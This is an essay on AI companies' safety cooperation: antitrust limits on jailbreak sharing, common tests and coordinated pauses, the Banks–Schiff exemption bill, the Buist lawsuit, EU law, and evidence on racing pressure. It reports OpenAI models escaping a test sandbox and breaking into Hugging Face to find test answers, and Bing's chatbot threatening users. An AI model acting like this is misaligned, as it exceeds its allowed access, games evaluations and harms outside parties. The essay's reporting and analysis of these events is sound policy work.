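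The C2PA's history fits this quite well, including its failures. Rival companies agreed on how to write a manifest, and many now attach one to their files. But platforms did worst at preserving the manifest and showing a clear label. A social network that does both faces the same small collective action problem as the supporters of the Partnership on AI's synthetic media framework. Brendan Quinn, who runs the IPTC, told Indicator that platforms had the talent to use C2PA "tomorrow" and lacked only the will to prioritise it.

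From 2 August 2026, laws in California and the EU began to add the missing obligation by requiring companies that offer AI generators to provide a public tool for detecting their output. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* examined 13 large providers and found that seven seemed to have no such tool. The laws were new, so this is weak evidence of how companies will behave once regulators start to enforce them. In December Instagram expanded its enforcement of AI labels, but Hutchinson's *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (2026) reported that the platform was putting more of the responsibility on the people who post the content.

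Several cases don't fit the division between technical standards and restraint. Apple could have used C2PA but rejected its approach for technical reasons, and Meta used a different marking from its fellow committee members. Both companies control a product that creates images and the software in which people view them, so a private system may be worth more to them than the table assumes. AILuminate doesn't fit because a company with an unsafe chatbot has something to lose from a common test, but may still accept one if it can join the working group without promising to act on the result. The AI Alliance was mostly an agreement about what kind of AI industry its members wanted, which is neither a technical standard nor a restraint.

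Companies have sometimes agreed on restraint as well. The 2022 recommendations, which were not binding, included limits on what customers could do. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to hold back models that were too dangerous, but each company decided for itself what counted as too dangerous. Agreement probably depends less on whether a measure involves restraint than on whether a company loses anything by keeping its word when a rival does not. A company usually loses nothing in that situation if it has only adopted a shared format or made a vague promise.

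These are only a few cases, and none of the groups tried to negotiate a common limit on the pace of AI development, so nobody knows how such talks would have gone. Commercial self-interest may not be the only reason they didn't try, since rivals take a much greater legal risk by agreeing to slow down than by agreeing on a file format.

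## Does competition law stop AI companies from cooperating on safety?

In the United States, competition law probably allows most of what the Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum have done. An agreement between rivals to stop training or releasing models is much riskier, and could be illegal even if they made it to prevent a disaster.

The main rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 law against contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Anyone who sues under it has to prove an agreement, so section 1 does not apply if Anthropic decides on its own to hold back a model that failed a safety test, but it may well apply if Anthropic and OpenAI promise each other to hold back their models.

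### Two ways to judge an agreement

Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, or "per se", without considering the companies' reasons. Price-fixing is the standard example, and agreements to limit output are usually treated the same way. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

A court would use the rule of reason to judge two AI companies that build a shared set of dangerous prompts for testing their models, and it would probably find little wrong. But if they agree that neither will sell a new coding model this year, a court might condemn the agreement without asking why they made it. The law is strict here because a price-fixing cartel faces the same collective action problem as AI companies that want to be careful, so a judge cannot tell from the companies' payoffs alone whether their cooperation protects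 the public or exploits it.

The rule of reason is also limited to effects on competition and does not cover public welfare in general. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, and the engineers could not escape the law by arguing that it was bad in their profession.

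The argument about racing pressure also holds that competition makes products dangerous. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks courts are unlikely to accept this argument, though they might be more lenient if the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mainly on people who never bought the product.

Safety can still help a company's case where making products safer also improves competition. If a common test showed buyers how safe each model was, developers would have a reason to compete on safety, and that sort of benefit counts under the rule of reason. A pause is harder to defend this way because it protects people by reducing competition.

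Even an agreement to limit output is not always automatically illegal. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because a sport can't exist without some agreement among the competing teams. It still found the limits illegal. AI companies would struggle to make the same argument, since OpenAI does not need Google's agreement to have a product to sell.

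### Telling a rival about a jailbreak

*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) considers how competition law might apply to proposals for cooperation between AI companies. Much of the later work comes from a single legal researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, so other lawyers might weigh the risks differently. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) covers forms of cooperation from joint testing to pauses and identifies four possible legal problems: limits on output, price-fixing, dividing up markets, and sharing commercially sensitive information.

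Only the last of these is likely to matter when one company warns another about a jailbreak. If Anthropic finds a prompt that makes its model write malicious code and sends the prompt to Google, Google learns how to fix a weakness but nothing about Anthropic's prices or launch dates, so the warning would probably not hurt customers.

Some of this sharing may already be exempt from antitrust law. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) points to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that exchange information about cyber threats or defences for cybersecurity purposes. Sharing information about a jailbreak that produces malicious code could reasonably qualify, but the case is weaker for a jailbreak that produces instructions for growing a dangerous virus, because the danger is biological.

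Sharing becomes riskier when it includes commercial plans. If Anthropic added that it would fix the problem in a higher-priced model due in March, Google could use this to set its own price and launch date. The Forum's sharing agreement reduces this risk by restricting what members share and how they may use it.

Acting together on the information would also be riskier than sharing it. The Forum's members can probably tell one another what covert copying of a model looks like, but if they agreed to cut off a customer they suspected of it, that customer could accuse them of a boycott.

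### Agreeing on a common test

Suppose several companies agree to run the same virology test before releasing a model. Courts usually judge industry standards under the rule of reason. If each company decides for itself what to do about a bad score, the agreement doesn't limit anyone's output. MLCommons already grades chatbots this way without stopping anyone from releasing one.

The legal risk increases if the companies promise not to release a model that fails a safety test, because their agreement affects which products customers can buy. A test can also harm competition if large companies design it so that smaller ones can't afford to run it.

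In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held an engineering society liable for the misuse of one of its safety standards. People connected to a maker of boiler safety devices had used their positions in the society to obtain an official letter suggesting that a rival's device was unsafe. The standards body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning would need to guard against similar abuse, particularly if it certifies auditors who judge its founders' competitors.

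In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already public. Felstead suggests they may have feared that testing unreleased models would attract regulators' attention. They may also have been reluctant to show a competitor an unfinished product, regardless of the law.

### Agreeing to pause

The most developed proposal for a pause is *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) by Alaga and Schuett. It works roughly as follows:

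1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it.
3. Other developers receive a warning and pause work on similar models.
4. The developers investigate the danger and add safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Suppose company A's model fails a test on biological weapons on 1 March, and company B therefore has to hold back a similar model it was going to release on 15 March. B's customers lose access to a new product because of a failure in A's model. This is what should happen from a safety point of view, since B's model may well have the same abilities, but to a competition lawyer it looks like an agreement between rivals to restrict output.

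Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Felstead assesses the legal risk of the first three and discusses what a legal duty to pause would change.

| Version | What makes a developer pause | Legal risk in the US |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | Its own decision, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| **Pausing agreement** | A promise to the other developers | High; a court might condemn it outright |
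| **Shared auditor** | A separate contract with an auditor that tests everyone's models | Easier to defend, but one company's failure still holds back another's product |
| **Legal requirement** | A statute | Mostly disappears, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

A voluntary pause is the safest legally but gives a developer the least assurance that its rivals will also stop. To get that assurance, the developer needs a commitment from them, a way to verify that they have stopped, and some penalty if they haven't. But these features would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. A company can lower its legal risk by making a pause vaguer, but that also makes the pause less likely to work.

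OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project had a similar problem. OpenAI could have stopped competing on its own without breaking section 1, but it had also promised to start assisting the other project, which would presumably have had to consent. In his March article, Felstead thought this arrangement might count as an agreement to restrict output. OpenAI dropped the promise the following month, so a court will probably never consider it.

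### How much of the problem is fear?

An agreement to pause carries real legal risk. Companies may fear the law more than they need to when sharing jailbreaks or building common tests, but they have reason to be cautious. Even a company that expects to win may spend years in court. Successful private plaintiffs can collect treble damages, or three times what they lost. If 10 million subscribers each proved that an agreement had cost them $2 a month for a year, their losses would be $240 million and the damages $720 million. State attorneys general can also sue, whatever federal officials think of the agreement.

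The Forum's sharing agreement took a year to prepare, which is some evidence that competition law affects what companies do. Anthropic also asked the US government in 2024 for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation were legal. But a company that would rather not tell its rivals about a weakness can also use competition law as an excuse. In arguing for a new exemption, Sunny Gandhi of the campaign group Encode AI said companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent".

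Outsiders cannot easily tell the two motives apart. If Congress exempted jailbreak warnings from competition law and companies still sent few of them, that would suggest the law had not been the main obstacle.

### Ways to reduce the risk

The easiest remedy is for the antitrust agencies to issue guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for federal antitrust enforcement, used to have guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including "safety zones" for agreements that were unlikely to do harm. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, arguing that they relied on outdated policy and did not reflect later developments in the law. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies have since opened a joint inquiry into new guidance, and several respondents asked them to protect cooperation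 on AI safety.

A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which sets out how the department views a specific plan. This is more work than reading general guidelines, but the company gets an answer about its own case.

Neither remedy would stop a customer from suing, because a federal official's promise not to prosecute does not bind private plaintiffs. A government waiver alone would therefore not remove the legal risk.

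The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives companies more protection in court. It requires judges to use the rule of reason for qualifying joint research. Companies that notify the Justice Department and the FTC of their project can also limit damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses. In the example above, the subscribers would get $240 million instead of $720 million. The act could suit a joint project to build safety tests, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes that Congress amend it to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce a specific risk, for a limited time and subject to review.

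| Remedy | What a company gains | Would it protect a pause? |
|---|---|---|
| **Federal guidelines** | A better idea of what officials will challenge | Only from federal officials, if they chose to include pauses |
| **Business review letter** | The Justice Department's view of its own plan | Only from the department, if it approved |
| **Notice under the research act** | Rule of reason, and no treble damages | No, unless Congress changes the act |
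| **Statutory exemption** | A defence against private lawsuits too | Yes, if Congress included pauses |

### The Banks–Schiff bill

On 23 July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105), which would create an exemption from competition law. The House companion bill of the same name, H.R. 9914 (2026), went to the Judiciary Committee.

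*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) describes two exemptions. One would let companies share information about AI security risks in good faith, if their only purpose is to prevent, investigate or reduce those risks. The other would let them coordinate to delay or limit the deployment of high-risk models, if they first give written notice. Companies could do either through an industry body, and the Frontier Model Forum is one of the examples given.

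The second exemption goes much further than the first, because it covers something close to an output restriction. It is also easy to miss, because the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage and does not mention delayed releases. It refers to sharing threat information and coordinating "defensive measures" against risks that include foreign copying of models, cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems.

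Even the bolder exemption might not cover an agreement to stop *training* models, since the sponsors refer only to deployment. Companies could perhaps agree to keep a dangerous model off the market, which would reduce the danger it posed to the public, while still racing to build stronger ones.

According to PolicyRisk's unofficial summary, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, the exemption would work as an affirmative defence. A customer could still sue, and the companies would have to prove they had acted in good faith and only for security. They would have to send the notice of any delay to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, describing the risk and the scope of the plan. Neither the summary nor the sponsors' announcements mention any need to wait for approval.

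The attorney general could ask a court to stop companies that abused the exemption, and price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts would remain illegal. Companies could therefore act quickly in an emergency, but without the certainty of an official decision in their favour.

Google was the only Forum member among the endorsers Schiff's office named. As of the end of August, PolicyRisk listed no votes on the Senate bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* shows that Representative Bob Latta, the House bill's lead sponsor, had also tried to attach a similar two-part exemption to other legislation. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported a similar effort in the Senate.

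### Buist v. Anthropic

The question reached a court on 18 September 2026, when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent subscribers to those services nationwide. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* identifies them as users in Florida and California.

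The plaintiffs allege that the four companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their products more slowly, so that subscribers would get less for their money. They want treble damages and an order to stop the alleged conduct. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

Their evidence consists almost entirely of public statements and press reports:

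- On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together.
- The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the proposals that day.
- Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the company did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.
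- OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. They also argue that the companies' mention of a waiver shows they knew they were taking a legal risk. This second argument could discourage other companies from being open, because an executive who publicly asks whether a safety discussion is legal might be providing evidence for a lawsuit.

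The companies had not commented when *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reported the case the next day. By early December, the press had not reported a formal defence or a ruling.

The companies' obvious defence would be that they made no agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs need to allege more than similar behaviour by competitors. Four executives can support the same idea without promising one another anything, and the published statements contain no common schedule or limit on training. Lehane's confirmation is stronger evidence of an agreement because it shows that three of the companies were in contact. But they could have worked together on safety without agreeing to slow down, and Stan's account of the statement does not include SpaceXAI.

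The plaintiffs would also have to show that the alleged agreement harmed them. Their legal theory is clearer than the size of their losses, because it is difficult to prove how much better a chatbot would have been if its developer had worked faster.

US law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, even if the regulation would reduce competition. The plaintiffs told the court that they object to the companies making their own arrangement before the government acts, not to their asking for rules or an exemption.

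### Would an exemption shelter collusion?

Altman's reply to Amodei helps opponents of an exemption. If OpenAI can start to reassure its rivals about safety without one, companies may not need an exemption to do much more than they do now. They can already publish test results, pause on their own and ask Congress to regulate everybody.

AI companies approached Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from competition law that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The Trump administration was hostile, calling the request "moat-digging", business slang for keeping competitors out. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing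 of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and argue for a different way to organise safety talks until the government takes the lead.

Companies could profit from a slowdown. Suppose four companies each charge $20 a month and plan to spend $5 billion this year training a better model. If they all delay for a year, none loses customers to the others' new models, and together they postpone $20 billion of spending. Their customers pay the same price for older models. The financial result is the same whether the executives fear a catastrophe or just want to spend less.

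This is a good argument against a broad exemption, which Felstead also opposes. It is weaker against an exemption for sharing jailbreaks, since companies can't easily raise prices by fixing security flaws. Gale Slater of American Compass, a conservative think tank, acknowledged in Banks' announcement that rivals can harm competition by sharing information, but thought the bill minimised that danger.

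The case for an exemption is strongest for pauses, because current law is most likely to prevent useful cooperation there, but pauses also offer the most room for abuse. Much would depend on whether someone outside the companies could verify that the danger was real and end the pause once it had passed. The Banks–Schiff bill offers some protection by providing for notice and possible court action, but officials would need enough technical knowledge to recognise a bad excuse. A law requiring every developer to pause at a defined threshold would avoid relying on the companies' good faith. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

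### How EU law compares

An American exemption would not protect companies in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also forbids agreements that restrict competition, but it allows an exception if the companies prove four things: the agreement improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are necessary, and real competition remains in the market. This gives companies a more explicit way than section 1 does to argue that an agreement has wider benefits.

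Joint safety research could fit this exception quite well. A 2023 EU regulation, which Felstead quotes, recognises that joint research is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets. But the consumer benefits the regulation describes include new products, quicker launches and lower prices. Companies that agreed to pause would have to explain why consumers were better off with a slower launch.

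EU officials have also punished rivals for agreeing to limit technical development, even when they had not fixed prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal requirement. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. An AI pause would differ in an important way, because it would be meant to make developers more careful, whereas the carmakers agreed to clean exhaust less than they could have. Even so, AI companies could not assume that an agreement about technology was legal just because it didn't fix prices.

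The EU's AI Act reduces the need for some agreements. It requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A company that runs these tests doesn't need its rivals to promise to do the same, because the law already requires them to.

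## Did these bodies reduce the pressure to race?

There is little public evidence that the Partnership on AI or the Frontier Model Forum led any company to test a model for longer or release it later. AI companies slowed down at times in 2026, but mostly after accidents or government orders, and they seem to have organised their best-known joint efforts without either body. The bodies may still have made it easier for one company to copy another's safeguards, which is a smaller effect and harder to see.

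### What would count as evidence?

Racing pressure is an incentive, so outsiders have to infer it from what companies do. If the pressure had eased, companies might be spending longer testing each new model, or delaying releases because of bad test results. The most convincing sign would be a company holding a model back even after a rival had launched a similar one, because that is when a company has the most to lose by waiting.

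*Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts, 98% of whom agreed that labs should test their models for dangerous capabilities. About 93% thought labs should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous ones.

A delay can have other causes, though. In September 2026, Sam Altman talked to OpenAI's staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. The company was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A shortage like that gives a company a reason to slow down that is unrelated to safety.

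Governments also delay models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 after US officials decided its abilities were similar to those that had led them to restrict Anthropic's models.

Even a clear change in conduct would not prove that a joint body had caused it, because nobody can observe how the industry would have behaved without that body. Suppose companies cut model testing from six months to one month. The Forum may have achieved nothing, or it may have stopped them from cutting testing to a week.

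Comparing members with outsiders doesn't solve this, because the Forum admits only companies that already have safety procedures. Comparing companies before and after they joined doesn't solve it either. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, the same month they signed the Seoul commitments, so either event could explain a later change in their behavior.

The best evidence would probably be an insider's account of a company delaying a launch because of something a rival told it through the Forum. No such account seems to be public.

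### The chatbot race

The Partnership on AI was six years old when OpenAI, one of its members, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two of the Partnership's founders, Google and Microsoft, then competed to put chatbots into their search engines. In December, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft presented a version of Bing built on OpenAI's technology the next day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance".

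Both launches showed signs of haste. Google's advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bing's chatbot generated threats against some of its first users and a declaration of love to another. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited the length of conversations, because long ones seemed to trigger this behavior. A few more weeks of testing might well have caught the problem.

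Anthropic's conduct is more revealing because the company held back at first. It trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This reason was sensible, since one more chatbot would no longer speed up the race by much, but it also means that Anthropic held back only until its rivals had launched.

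Despite the competition, companies did not cut corners on every release. OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023.

The Partnership had never tried to influence when its members released products, so it would be unfair to count the chatbot race as its failure. But Google and Microsoft researchers had been meeting there for six years, and still neither company seems to have trusted the other enough to delay releasing its chatbot.

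### Testing in days instead of months

On 11 April 2025, two weeks after the Forum's members signed their agreement on sharing information, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Eight people familiar with the testing told the newspaper that competition was to blame. Some testers had less than a week with a new model, o3, before its planned release, whereas GPT-4's testers had six months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

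OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. That could account for some of the change, because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. The reply is less reassuring about dangers that people find only by working with a model for weeks. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, also noted that it had relatively little time with o3.

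The newspaper's report concerned only OpenAI, so it doesn't establish that the whole industry was testing less. It is still awkward for the Forum, because OpenAI was a founding member and tests for dangerous capabilities were among the main subjects of the Forum's work.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Frontier safety frameworks ought to protect tests and safeguards from the pressure to race, because a company decides in advance what it will do. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all made parts of their frameworks depend on what their rivals do.

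The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the rival has released such a model and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, so these terms may change.

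Anthropic had a similar clause in its own policy from 2024. The company reasoned that if a less careful developer had already created a danger, Anthropic's model would add little to it. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and, Time reported, dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. It promised instead to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

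Google DeepMind stated the condition more generally in its 2025 framework. It recommended its safeguards to the whole industry, and warned that whether it adopted them itself might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

These clauses have some logic, because a company that promises to be careful whatever happens may lose the market to one that isn't. But they also allow a single careless developer to lower everyone's standards. Suppose, using invented scores for the strength of safeguards, that companies A and B both score 10 and company C releases an equally dangerous model with a score of 2. A clause like OpenAI's would let A and B each drop to 3, which is still more protective than C, if they judged that this added little to the total risk.

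A joint body could make such clauses less dangerous by checking whether its members' safeguards are comparable, so that none lowers its own because of a rumour. The Forum doesn't check this. It could do even less if C were xAI or DeepSeek, which are not members.

OpenAI promised to announce any use of its clause, and there is no public sign that it has done so. So the clauses are better evidence of what companies expect their rivals to do than of any drop in safeguards.

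### Accidents and slowdowns in 2026

The best evidence of restraint comes from the summer and autumn of 2026, starting with an accident at OpenAI. In July the company disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. According to Axios, Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

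On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons, the breach and early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also gave up some computing power, about 20% by Constantin's estimate, to expand its monitoring of models, which suggests that it did not care only about speed.

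The worries about Astra did not delay its release for long, and it was out by 11 September. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI decided to release it widely with stronger safeguards and to limit its most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

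OpenAI found a danger, added protection and only then released the model, which may be what a safety framework is supposed to achieve. The episode may also reflect racing pressure. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic was courting customers the same week and that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

Two later disclosures are clearer. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), citing TechCrunch, reported in *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which hurt its competitive position. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of frontier models by six weeks.

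These delays are evidence against the common claim that no AI company can slow down on its own, because two direct rivals each did so for a while. They are only weak evidence that the joint bodies helped. OpenAI's pause followed a string of security incidents, which are enough to explain it. Anthropic said that no accident had prompted its delay, but it had plenty of reasons to act that had nothing to do with the Forum. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been calling publicly for a slowdown, and David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, had dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government.

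Even a general lull did not require an agreement. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (August 2026), Siegler compared the frontier to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but added that AI companies had no formal agreement to do this.

### Who arranged the cooperation?

Rival companies cooperated more in 2025 and 2026 than before. If the joint bodies had arranged this cooperation, it would be a good argument for them, even with no example of a delayed release.

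In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic found that o3 was better aligned with safety goals than its own models, and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable to simulated misuse. By publishing the o3 result, Anthropic gave a rival good publicity, so the exercise was more than a public relations stunt.

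The two companies seem to have organised the tests directly. They announced the tests on their own blogs, as Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported. Both had signed the Forum's sharing agreement a few months earlier, which may have made their lawyers more comfortable with the idea. All the models were already public, so the results could not have delayed a launch.

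Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause in June 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* describes a scheme in which labs could verify that their rivals had stopped or slowed, so that nobody could use the pause to get ahead in secret. Companies in a stag hunt need this kind of assurance. Anthropic planned to have its research institute explore the idea with others. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that decisions about pace should not be left to any one lab or company, and that democratic governments must set the rules. The two companies, which had helped found the Forum nearly three years earlier, were disagreeing in public about who should control the speed of AI development.

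In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to control the pace. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Fortune that they wanted the option of a pause but did not want one yet.

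The employees addressed the government, not the Forum, which had been founded just over three years earlier. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added in a comment that he would like labs to "start designing these mechanisms voluntarily" before the government got involved.

Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), proposed three steps:

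1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to outside evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did. Amodei acknowledged that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult, and within a week four consumers sued over an alleged slowdown. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk's endorsement was the most surprising of those the essay received from rival leaders that day, because he had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown.

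Amodei also argued that democratic countries could slow down only so much, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies lost more time than their lead. The Forum's director had told Congress in June that this lead was perhaps four to six months. If both are right, an agreement among American companies could slow development by a few months at most, however well the companies trusted one another.

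*AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were meanwhile discussing their planned standards body in private. The voluntary accord that six companies signed with the White House that month covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), none of which limits the speed of AI development.

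Agreeing on a limit turned out to be difficult. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals the industry had discussed, and expected OpenAI to find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree on one. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a shared measure for industry-wide limits, according to Stanciuc's (2026) *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

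Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is roughly as unsure of the next word as someone choosing at random among eight words, and a better model might score 5. Companies could agree, for example, not to go below 5 without certain safeguards. But the score depends on the text and on how a model splits it into pieces, so equally capable models from two labs may score 5 and 6. Pachocki acknowledged that comparisons between labs were difficult. Perplexity also misses much of what a model gains by reasoning step by step.

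A week later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They thought common standards were needed to keep cautious companies from falling behind, which is close to the argument Askell and colleagues had made seven years earlier. Altman and Brockman did not explain how anyone would enforce the limits.

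The last example is the joint statement on cryptography that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, the companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. Both are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

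Both companies showed some restraint, since either could have impressed customers and investors by being first to publish the details of a striking result. But they did not agree to slow down. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

The discovery also seems to be what the Forum's members had in mind when they agreed to share information about "capabilities of concern". The two companies did not mention the Forum in their statement, and it is unclear whether either used the Forum's channel to warn the other. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, instead describe coordination with the Trump administration, after a week of mixed messages that had confused even security experts. Three days earlier, eight technology companies had jointly backed the National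 Security Agency's call for faster upgrades to encryption.

### How the bodies could have helped

A defender of the joint bodies could reply that cooperation takes preparation, and that the people who do this work rarely get credit for it. The companies' policy staff had served together on the Forum's board for years before the talks of September 2026, and their lawyers had spent a year working out what rivals may tell one another. Cooperation is easier to start with that preparation than without it, and two companies that already have a legal agreement and each other's contact details can respond to an emergency faster.

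The Forum also helped companies describe their safety work in the same terms. When Altman and Brockman proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards as their models cross capability thresholds, they were in effect asking for a frontier safety framework for the whole industry. Rivals would find such a framework much harder to discuss if each defined "threshold" differently.

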